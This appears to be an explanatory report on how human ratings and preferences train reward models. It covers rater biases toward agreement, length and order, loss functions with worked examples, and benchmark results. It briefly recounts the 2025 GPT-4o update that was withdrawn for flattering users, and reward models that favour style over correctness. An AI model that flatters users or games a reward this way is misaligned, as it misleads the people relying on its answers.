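Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they have equal amounts. Each α is the weight of the corresponding feature, and σ is again the logistic function.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. With everything else equal, any single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a response by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Raters also favoured truthful responses. If truthfulness had the same weight as matching the user's beliefs, raters would prefer a response that agreed with the user's mistake over one that corrected it half the time.

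Together, the 23 features correctly predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of new pairs. A large reward model trained on the same data was correct in about 72%, so the features seem to capture most of what such a model could learn from these labels.

However, agreeing with the user is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim should be corrected or challenged. They studied three datasets of human preferences: one from Anthropic, one of votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, for which raters in five countries compared four responses at a time. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. The table shows how the preferred response compared with the alternative.

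| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 55.3% of the time, with ties counted as half, which is close to the earlier result. Although only Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features of the responses, both results suggest a real but fairly small preference for agreement.

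Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreeable responses is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter. Their Arena results don't fit this conclusion very well. The difference on Arena was 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 23.4 points, the largest figure they highlight for any dataset, when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

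One possible reason is that Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has a personal stake in the answer, unlike a paid rater who reads the same prompt. This bears on Schulman's question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. For example, Arena's two responses usually come from different models, and the better model might also be more agreeable.

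People also give lower ratings to assistants that maintain their position when users disagree. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be more or less sycophantic. In a separate test with simulated users who kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic.

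Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or its tone. The topics were matters of opinion, so the ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers to right ones.

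The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks rather than 1-to-5 scores. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the update had added a reward based on these clicks. The company believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Early tests with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

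The rollback is evidence about users' quick reactions, not about paid raters' 1-to-5 scores. Users who click thumbs-up have no written definition of what the rating means and no instructions to check facts. The rollback does show what can happen when a developer gives more weight to whether people liked an answer.

### The order of the responses

NVIDIA's raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, either because they read Response 2 last or because stronger models wrote it more often.

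The helpfulness scores show a nearly identical pattern. Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%, a difference of 5.4 percentage points compared with 5.1 for the preferences. Response 2 may have been better on average, but the same raters scored the two responses one after the other, so the order could also have influenced their scores. Showing the same pairs to other raters in reverse order would separate the two explanations.

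Even if order were the whole explanation, it would have moved only about 2.6% of pairs from Response 1 to Response 2, since each position would otherwise have won about 39%. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the position biases of 25% to 75% that earlier research found when GPT-4 and Claude acted as judges.

### Immediate scores and later benefits

Raters usually score a response within minutes of reading it and rarely have to use it, so they can't tell whether code will still work next month or whether a student will remember a lesson. Suppose a student asks for help with an equation, and one response gives the full solution while the other gives a hint and asks the student to try the next step. The first does more of what the student asked and would probably score higher, even if the student would learn more from the second.

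Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in a Microsoft Research experiment, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with help from an AI chat tool, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half the participants used a version that made them plan before it wrote anything. It asked about their message, their readers and the outcome they wanted, then helped them break the task into parts. Everyone used the ordinary tool for the second brief.

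The table gives the averages for the first brief.

| Measure | Ordinary tool | Tool with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the brief, scored by a language model (1 to 4) | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| Helpfulness of the tool (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.78 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Time taken | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Remembered the topic three days later | 45.6% | 64.6% |

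The planning tool led to better briefs, but its users found it less helpful. The gain was small in the language model's scores, at about 0.09 points, but much larger in human ratings of a sample of 107 briefs, at 0.44 points for the first task. Those who had used the tool also wrote better second briefs without it, by 0.07 points in the model's scores and 0.43 in the human ratings.

The participants weren't necessarily wrong to rate the planning tool lower. It took them nearly 12 minutes longer, and someone with a deadline might reasonably prefer a slightly worse brief. Each participant also used only one version for the first brief, so they couldn't see how much the planning had helped. The memory result is the weakest part of the evidence, because only 159 people took the follow-up survey and they only had to name the topic.

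The experiment also differs from ordinary rating work because participants rated a whole tool once instead of scoring individual responses. Paid raters don't have to do the extra work a response creates for the user, so they might not lower its score for that work. But they don't see the better brief either, so their scores can't reflect that benefit.

### Raters' written reasons

Clear guidelines might limit these biases. NVIDIA gave its raters an order of priorities and required them to explain each preference in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each explanation discussed any of 24 factors drawn from research by Sharma and colleagues. The table shows the share of explanations that mentioned each group of factors and some of the individual factors.

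| Group | Share of explanations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 1.4% | Matches the prompt's writing style (1.0%), agrees with the user's stated views (0.3%) or implied views (0.03%) |
| Stylistic | 5.9% | Engaging (2.7%), friendly (1.4%), persuasive (1.0%), authoritative (0.3%) |
| Close to NVIDIA's own criteria | 90.1% | Informative (63.7%), well written (38.0%), concise (19.7%), structured (13.5%) |

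Wang and colleagues take the low shares for sycophancy and style as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. But their grouping understates the importance of style because it leaves "well written" and "structured" out of the stylistic group. Raters mentioned good writing more than six times as often as everything in that group combined.

A bigger problem is that people don't always know why they prefer something. Hosking and colleagues gave raters some responses that answered a different prompt. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the prompt, and the raters' instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms. Yet they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched responses. They seem to have decided that a response was bad and then found errors in it.

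A rater who likes a response's confident tone may believe that the response is more accurate and give that as the reason. The language model would then classify the explanation under correctness. Hardly any raters would write that they chose a response because it sounded sure of itself or agreed with the user, so we would expect low percentages for these reasons whether or not the bias exists.

NVIDIA's guidelines also told raters which reasons were legitimate. A rater whose explanation follows the guidelines may not have followed them when choosing. The study had no group of raters working without the guidelines, so it can't show how much difference the guidelines made.

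A better test would apply Sharma and colleagues' method to NVIDIA's data. If agreement with the user or a confident tone still predicted raters' choices among equally accurate responses, the guidelines would not have removed the bias.

### Reducing the biases

Tone still affects raters when they are asked about specific errors instead of for one overall score. The raters who missed errors in assertive responses had been asked this way. They also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa), because facts take more effort to check. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters could help, and their own careful checks found errors that the raters had missed. NVIDIA's instruction to search the internet should help for the same reason, but NVIDIA hasn't published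 a comparison with raters who didn't search.

The wording of guidelines can affect sycophancy, at least when a language model does the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grades from an automated judge, whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Models graded for these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to increase sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer who asks for supportive answers may therefore get slightly more sycophantic ones, but human raters could respond differently to such instructions.

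Randomising the order of responses stops position from favouring one model. In NVIDIA's data, raters preferred the second response in 53% of pairs with a winner. At that rate, if two models were equally good, the one whose responses always came second would seem better. With random order, each would win half the time, though individual preferences could still be wrong.

Developers can also adjust for length after collecting the judgments. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues did this for a leaderboard on which a language model compares assistants' answers. They estimated how much a difference in length affected the model's choices, then calculated which answer would have won if both had been the same length. The adjustment raised the correlation between the leaderboard's ranking and the ranking from human votes on Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the human voters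 may also prefer long answers.

Adjusting for length can also hide real differences in quality. If one answer is longer because it covers a side effect that the other leaves out, treating the two as equally long hides part of the reason it is better.

The simplest way to keep formatting from affecting scores is to remove it before anyone judges the text. Kewenig and colleagues did this after finding that headings and other formatting affected their language model's scores. On the unformatted briefs, the model's scores for organisation were only 0.05 points higher for people who had used the planning tool. Human raters saw the briefs with their formatting, and their scores showed a 0.56-point advantage for the first task. The headings may have raised the human scores, but the model also used a narrower range of scores than people did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting.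 Having human raters score the same briefs with and without formatting would isolate it.

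## How do scores and preference strengths train a reward model?

A reward model learns from raters' labels, so it also learns any bias the raters share. Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions. They replace the layer that picks the next token with a small one that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the reward. This number is meaningless at first. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a formula whose value is larger the worse the rewards fit the labels.

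The loss determines how much of each label the reward model can use. Some losses use the score, some use only which response won, and some use both which response won and the preference strength.

### Predicting the score

A regression reward model predicts the score that a response received. Its loss is the squared error, where r is the reward and s is the score:

loss = (r − s)²

A prediction of 2.5 for a response that scored 3 has a loss of 0.25, and a prediction of 1 has a loss of 4. The model minimises this loss by predicting the average score of similar responses. Averaging treats the steps of the scale as equal, although the scale is only ordinal.

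Squared error also doesn't account for which of two responses should win. In the Berlin Wall example, the polished answer A with the wrong year scored 3 out of 5, and the plain, correct answer B scored 4. NVIDIA stores these scores as 2 and 3. Suppose two reward models give these answers the following rewards.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Total squared error | Ranks B first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
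| First model | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.72 | No |
| Second model | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.42 | Yes |

The first model has the lower loss, although it gives the higher score to the answer with the wrong year. The second model ranks the answers correctly and predicts the right gap between their scores, but its loss is higher because both its predictions are too low.

A regression model's rewards keep the meaning of the rating scale. Wang and colleagues found that the rewards typically stay between 0 and 4, so a 3 still means "mostly helpful".

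### Predicting which response won

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs. It takes its name from two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that a rater will prefer one response:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ is again the logistic function. Let d be the reward of the response the rater preferred minus the reward of the other. The model then gave the rater's actual choice a probability of σ(d), and training tries to make that probability as high as possible across all pairs. This is the same as minimising the negative of its natural logarithm:

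plain loss = −log σ(d)

If d is 1, the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If d is −1, the model scored the wrong response higher, and the loss is 1.313. In the Berlin Wall example, d is −0.2 for the first model and 1 for the second, so their losses are 0.798 and 0.313. The second model therefore has the lower plain loss, although the first has the lower squared error.

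Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The rewards have no fixed zero or range. On one set of test responses, the rewards from Wang and colleagues' best model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7. A response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one, so that reward doesn't mean the response is bad.

Rewards learned only from pairs can still rise with quality on average. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three raters score each answer from 1 to 7, and higher-scoring answers tended to get higher rewards from models it had trained this way.

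### Adding the preference strength

The plain loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Two modified losses use the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta introduced the margin loss, which subtracts m from the difference in rewards. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by m:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

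scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

Suppose d is 1 and the rater chose "much better". The margin loss is −log σ(−2) = 2.127, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.313 = 0.940.

The gradient measures how much the loss changes when d changes slightly, so it shows how strongly a pair affects training. All three losses fall as d rises, so training widens the difference in rewards. The size of the gradient is σ(−d) for the plain loss, σ(m − d) for the margin loss and m × σ(−d) for the scaled loss. The table gives each loss at d = 1, with the size of its gradient in brackets.

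| Rater's label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0.313 (0.269) | 0.693 (0.500) | 0.313 (0.269) |
| Better (m = 2) | 0.313 (0.269) | 1.313 (0.731) | 0.627 (0.538) |
| Much better (m = 3) | 0.313 (0.269) | 2.127 (0.881) | 0.940 (0.807) |

At d = 1, the margin and scaled gradients for a "much better" label are similar. They differ much more when the model is badly wrong or confidently right. The next table gives the gradient's size for "much better" labels only.

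| Difference in rewards, d | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 0.953 | 0.998 | 2.858 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 3 (confidently right) | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |

The margin loss keeps a large gradient on pairs the model already ranks correctly, until the difference in rewards is well above the margin. The scaled loss has its largest gradients on serious mistakes and a gradient near zero on pairs the model confidently ranks correctly.

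The two losses also rest on different assumptions about what a strength label means. Suppose a reward model can't tell three pairs apart, so it gives them all the same difference in reward between the longer and the shorter response. The rater judged the longer response "much better" in two pairs and the shorter one "slightly better" in the third.

- The plain loss counts two votes against one. It is lowest when the model gives the longer response a probability of 2/3, which is a difference of 0.69.
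- The scaled loss counts six votes against one, because each "much better" counts three times. The probability becomes 6/7 and the difference 1.79.
- The margin loss is lowest at a difference of about 3.03, close to the margin for "much better".

The margin loss therefore assumes a distance in reward between the responses that grows by the same amount at each level. The scaled loss makes no assumption about distance, but it assumes that one "much better" label is as much evidence as three "slightly better" labels. In both cases, the developer chooses the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead of estimating them from the data.

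Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss is too harsh on correct predictions. In their example, the model favours the right response by 1 and the label is "much better", so the loss is the 2.127 above. They suggest that such a high loss could move the model away from predictions it already gets right. Training on that pair alone can't do this, because the gradient always widens the difference in the right direction. A more convincing concern is that the margin loss devotes much of the training to pairs the model already ranks correctly, possibly making it worse at ranking others.

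They also argue that the scaled loss is less sensitive to raters' mistakes, because raters probably make more of them on slight preferences, which it weights less. The small repeat test on ChatGPT questions fits this, since people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. But when a rater wrongly chooses "much better", the scaled loss triples the effect of the mistake.

A different approach turns the strength into a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a version with four strengths, for which the developer sets the probabilities at 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. If p is the probability for a label, the loss is:

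soft-label loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so the four strengths correspond to reward differences of about 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If a pair's difference is larger than the value for its strength, training reduces it. The plain, margin and scaled losses never reduce the difference for a single pair. But the developer still has to guess the probabilities.

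### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* reports how much margins helped on real labels. Meta's raters chose among four preference strengths, the weakest being "negligibly better / unsure". From strongest to weakest, Meta tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each helpfulness reward model picked the response the rater preferred, compared with 50% for random guessing.

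| Rater's label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points from the strongest preference label to the weakest, while adding a margin never changed it by more than 1.6 points. Meta attributes the drop to the subtle differences between similar responses, which raters judge more subjectively. Raters also agreed less on these pairs, so part of the drop comes from the labels, and a better loss could not remove that part.

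The margins helped most on the pairs with the clearest winner. Meta considers those pairs the most important for improving the assistant, so the gain of 1.6 points there may matter more than the overall gain of 0.5. But Meta gives only one figure for each setting, with no range from repeated training runs. It held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches for testing. Even if all 14,000 counted towards these results, each overall accuracy would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that, but it doesn't show how much the results would change if Meta trained the same model again.

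As a side effect, the margins tended to split the rewards into a high group and a low group, and the split was clearer with large margins. We would expect this from the gradients, because the margin loss keeps widening differences that are already large. Meta warned that the split could affect later training of the assistant, since some training methods are sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

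Strength labels also became less varied as the assistant improved over the 14 batches. Raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers, so the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" fell.

Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling", meaning that the margin helped less as the dataset grew. This may be because a Bradley-Terry model trained on enough pairs can learn how far apart responses are without a margin. If responses of one kind beat those of another 95% of the time, the plain loss already produces a large difference in rewards. A strength label provides some of that information from a single pair, so it should matter most when data is scarce.

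For some prompts, Meta also had people edit the preferred response to improve it. This gave the reward model three responses in a clear order: edited, preferred and rejected.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the cost of collecting preference strengths from raters, and reports better accuracy. If margins can help without strength labels, some of the small gain in Llama 2 may have come from the shape of the loss rather than from the raters' labels.

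### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same responses

Most datasets have either scores or preferences, which makes it hard to compare regression with Bradley-Terry training, but HelpSteer2-Preference has both. Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The overall result is the average of the four accuracies.

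Some of the Bradley-Terry models started from the ordinary language model, and others from the reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores.

| Training | From the language model | From the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Regression, all five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
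| Bradley-Terry with scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley-Terry do about equally well if the Bradley-Terry model makes good use of preference strength, and that the two work best in sequence. They then moved the model's weights a little further in the direction they had changed between the first stage and the second. This raised the leaderboard score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

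These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. With 2,985 test pairs, an accuracy near 93% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, not counting variation between training runs. Every model was tested on the same pairs, as in Meta's comparison, which makes the estimated differences between models somewhat more precise.

How they selected models adds further uncertainty. They tried three learning rates (how far each update changes the model) and tested up to four saved versions from each run. They reported the version with the best RewardBench result, so each figure is the best of up to 12 attempts on the test itself. For the model trained on all five qualities, they also used RewardBench to choose how much weight to give each quality. That should have favoured this model, yet it scored lower than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

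Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts shared some wording with RewardBench prompts. When they removed those prompts and retrained the best two-stage model, its result fell from 93.7 to 93.3, which they describe as not very different. If such a small change in the data can go with a difference of 0.4 points, the 0.3-point difference between helpfulness regression and the scaled loss doesn't show which is better.

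The scaled loss's 1.2-point lead over the plain and margin losses is more credible, especially since it also led when training started from the regression model. But compared with the plain loss, it scored 3.2 points higher on Chat-Hard and 2.7 higher on Safety, and 1.9 lower on Reasoning. Showing that the scaled loss is better would require training each version several times and choosing the saved models without looking at their test scores.

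The two-stage result also helps show whether direct comparisons add anything to scores. When Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with preferences computed from the helpfulness score gaps, the result was 92.9, compared with 93.0 before the second stage and 93.7 with the raters' own preferences. The lack of improvement from the computed preferences makes sense, because the first stage had already used all the information in the score gaps. However, the 0.7-point gain from the raters' own preferences is subject to the same doubts as the other differences.

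The order of the stages also mattered. Training on preferences first and then on scores gave 92.2, lower than training on scores alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of Bradley-Terry rewards, which makes the squared errors very large when the model first starts predicting scores from 0 to 4.

Changing the data affected results as much as changing the loss. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairs with widely spread labels, the two-stage model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

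They also trained a model to write a comparison like the raters' explanations before naming the better response. It reached 88.1, while a version that learned to name the better response without explaining reached 90.0, so the written reasons didn't help here.

### Why NVIDIA stopped using RewardBench

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's 2025 dataset paper, uses the scaled loss because of the 2024 comparison. But it argues that RewardBench, the test used in that comparison, is no longer suitable for judging strong reward models.

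The test contains accidental clues to which response is correct. In its maths pairs, the correct response puts the answer in a box, while the wrong response puts it after the words "# Answer". A reward model could learn to prefer the box without checking the maths. GPT-4 also decided which response was better in some of the Chat-Hard pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. Wang and colleagues noticed this in 2024. Their best model was within about 2 points of a leading rival on the Chat-Hard pairs that people had judged, but 11 to 19 points behind on those that GPT-4 had judged. The rival's training data appears to have included GPT-4's judgments.

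The other problem is that the best models already exceeded 95%, which left little room to show improvement.

NVIDIA switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench creates wrong responses to its chat questions by inserting an error into a good response from a single model, sometimes by changing only one word, and people check the result. It also varies the length and formatting of both the right and wrong responses. In its hard pairs, the wrong response is longer or has more formatting than the right one. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

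The reward model that led RewardBench with a score of 94.1 scored 70.7% on RM-Bench and 48.0% on its hard pairs, slightly worse than guessing. When style and correctness conflicted, the model often ranked responses by style. A one-point difference on RewardBench may therefore have little to do with recognising better answers. We can't tell from these results which loss is better, because NVIDIA didn't retest the 2024 alternatives.

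The new data made a larger difference. NVIDIA trained all of the following models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the scaled loss.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general, science and coding prompts | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, prompts in languages other than English | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
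| HelpSteer3-Preference, all prompts | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

Each of the two specialised models did better than the other on one of two tests, and a model trained on all the data did worse than the better specialised model on both. The model trained on general, science and coding prompts depended much more on response length. It scored a short correct response above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. The model trained on other languages did so 84.7% and 78.3% of the time. Both models used the same loss, so this difference came from the labels and the responses.

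NVIDIA also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The best reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench with one critique per response. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the best results to 85.5% and 78.6%. Even a single critique takes more than 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward, which is a drawback when training an assistant.

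### Learning the distance between strength levels

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all require the developer to put a number on each strength. Afsharrad and colleagues' ordered model learns its cut-offs from the labels instead. It has the same form as the model for single scores, with the difference between two rewards in place of one response's quality:

P(label ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − d)

In this formula, d is the reward of Response 2 minus the reward of Response 1, k is one of NVIDIA's labels from −3 to 3, and each ζ is a cut-off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pair's label.

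As an invented example, suppose the cut-offs are −3.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and d is 1. The probability that the label is "Response 2 is better" is σ(3.5 − 1) − σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.924 − 0.622 = 0.302. The table shows how each label would affect d, with the size of the gradient in brackets.

| Rater's label | Range of d | Probability at d = 1 | Loss | Effect on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 2 much better | Above 3.5 | 7.6% | 2.579 | Increases it (0.924) |
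| Response 2 better | 1.5 to 3.5 | 30.2% | 1.198 | Increases it (0.547) |
| Response 2 slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 1.407 | None |
| No overall preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 1.634 | Reduces it (0.440) |
| Response 1 slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | 2.239 | Reduces it (0.742) |
| Response 1 better | −3.5 to −1.5 | 6.5% | 2.735 | Reduces it (0.913) |
| Response 1 much better | Below −3.5 | 1.1% | 4.511 | Reduces it (0.989) |

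In the ordered model, the label "slightly better" leaves d unchanged at 1, because 1 is exactly in the middle of the label's range, but would reduce d if it were 3. The plain, margin and scaled losses would increase d in both cases. The ordered model can therefore learn that two responses are close in quality. It can also learn from pairs without an overall preference, which NVIDIA leaves out of training.

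If raters reserve "much better" for extreme cases, training moves the last cut-off outwards, so the steps between strengths don't have to be equal. The cut-offs for the two sides of the form can be separate or mirror each other.

Rewards and cut-offs have no natural unit. If every pair already falls in the right range, doubling them all makes the model more confident and lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so the rewards and cut-offs could grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for large cut-offs.

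They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave 12 results for each loss. The following table shows averages of their published results.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | All 12 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, mirrored cut-offs | 78.5% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
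| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordered, separate cut-offs for each side | 75.1% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 66.8% |

The ordered model with mirrored cut-offs had the best average and came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons, which also included a second kind of ordered loss. But it led the scaled loss by less than 2 points, and the ranking of the losses changed between language models. For example, with Zephyr-7B trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, the soft-label loss scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for the model with mirrored cut-offs. Each result comes from a single training run, and all runs used the same random seed.

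These results also weaken the case for the scaled loss over the margin loss. The scaled loss scored higher on RewardBench and the margin loss on RM-Bench, and their overall averages were almost equal. NVIDIA's 2024 result may therefore depend on its larger language model, on RewardBench, or on chance.

Results also varied when Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately changed between 25% and 100% of the labels by one level and retrained the ordered model. Its RewardBench average ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They call this essentially unchanged, but the 3.8-point range is about twice the ordered model's average lead over the scaled loss.

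The main comparison didn't include the plain loss, so it can't show how much preference strength helps. In a separate test on RewardBench, the ordered model made 282 errors and a plain Bradley-Terry model made 433. When the ordered model made an error, it gave the wrong response a reward 0.50 higher than the right one on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. However, the penalty on cut-offs can shrink all of the ordered model's reward differences, including those on pairs it gets right. A fairer comparison would divide each model's average error by its typical difference between two rewards.

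The ordered model can also predict the strength label itself, which tests more directly whether it has learned the distances. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and was within one level 72.5% of the time. (Elsewhere, the paper reports higher figures for validation data, about 55% and 85%.) For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted cut-offs to reward models already trained with the other losses. The best of those predicted 16.1% of labels exactly and 48.7% within one level.

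That comparison probably makes learning the cut-offs during training look more useful than it is. In HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, 22% of pairs have no overall preference and 33% have a slight one. If the 448 pairs have a similar mix, someone who always guessed "no overall preference" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. All the models with cut-offs fitted after training did worse than this, so the fitting seems to have gone wrong. The ordered model's 72.5% is well above 55%, which is better evidence that it learned something about preference strength.

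The ordered model drops the assumption of equal steps but assumes that one set of cut-offs fits every rater and prompt. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters chose stronger labels than Translated's, so shared cut-offs may fit neither group well. A developer could fit separate cut-offs for each vendor while keeping a single reward model.

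## How much of the rating's information reaches the assistant?

When a rater scores two responses 5 and 3, the scores record how good each response is, which one is better, and by how much. The numbers themselves never reach the assistant. Developers use them to choose examples for the assistant to imitate, to train it directly on pairs, or to train a reward model that then guides it, and each of these methods discards part of the rating's information.

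| Route | Absolute score | Preference strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating responses above a threshold | Only whether the response passed | Lost | Lost |
| Direct preference optimisation, plain | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Direct preference optimisation, margin or scaled | Lost | Kept, at the levels on the form | Kept |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Mostly lost | Kept as far as the reward model learned it | Kept |

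### Filtering examples by score

The developer trains the assistant to reproduce only the responses that score at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 3 on NVIDIA's 0-to-4 scale, the assistant imitates only responses that are at least "mostly helpful". A response that scored 4 then counts no more than one that scored 3. Responses that scored 2 or less have no effect, even as examples of what to avoid.

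Raters can't score enough responses to select training data by a score threshold, so a reward model often supplies the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that an absolute threshold needs a regression reward model, whose outputs keep the meaning of the rating scale. A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores can identify the best of ten responses to the same prompt, but they don't show whether that response is good. Few responses to hard prompts will pass a fixed threshold, however, so the assistant may learn mostly from easy prompts.

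### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, treats the assistant's own probabilities as a reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability of the response now ÷ probability at the start of training)

The developer chooses β, and a smaller value lets the assistant differ more from the model it started as. DPO puts the implicit rewards of the two responses into the same loss that trains a Bradley-Terry reward model.

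In the Berlin Wall example, the plain, correct answer B beats the polished answer A, which gives the wrong year. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are 0, so the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes B 20 times as likely as before and A half as likely. B's implicit reward is then 0.1 × log 20 = 0.300, and A's is 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069. The difference is 0.369, and the loss falls to 0.526.

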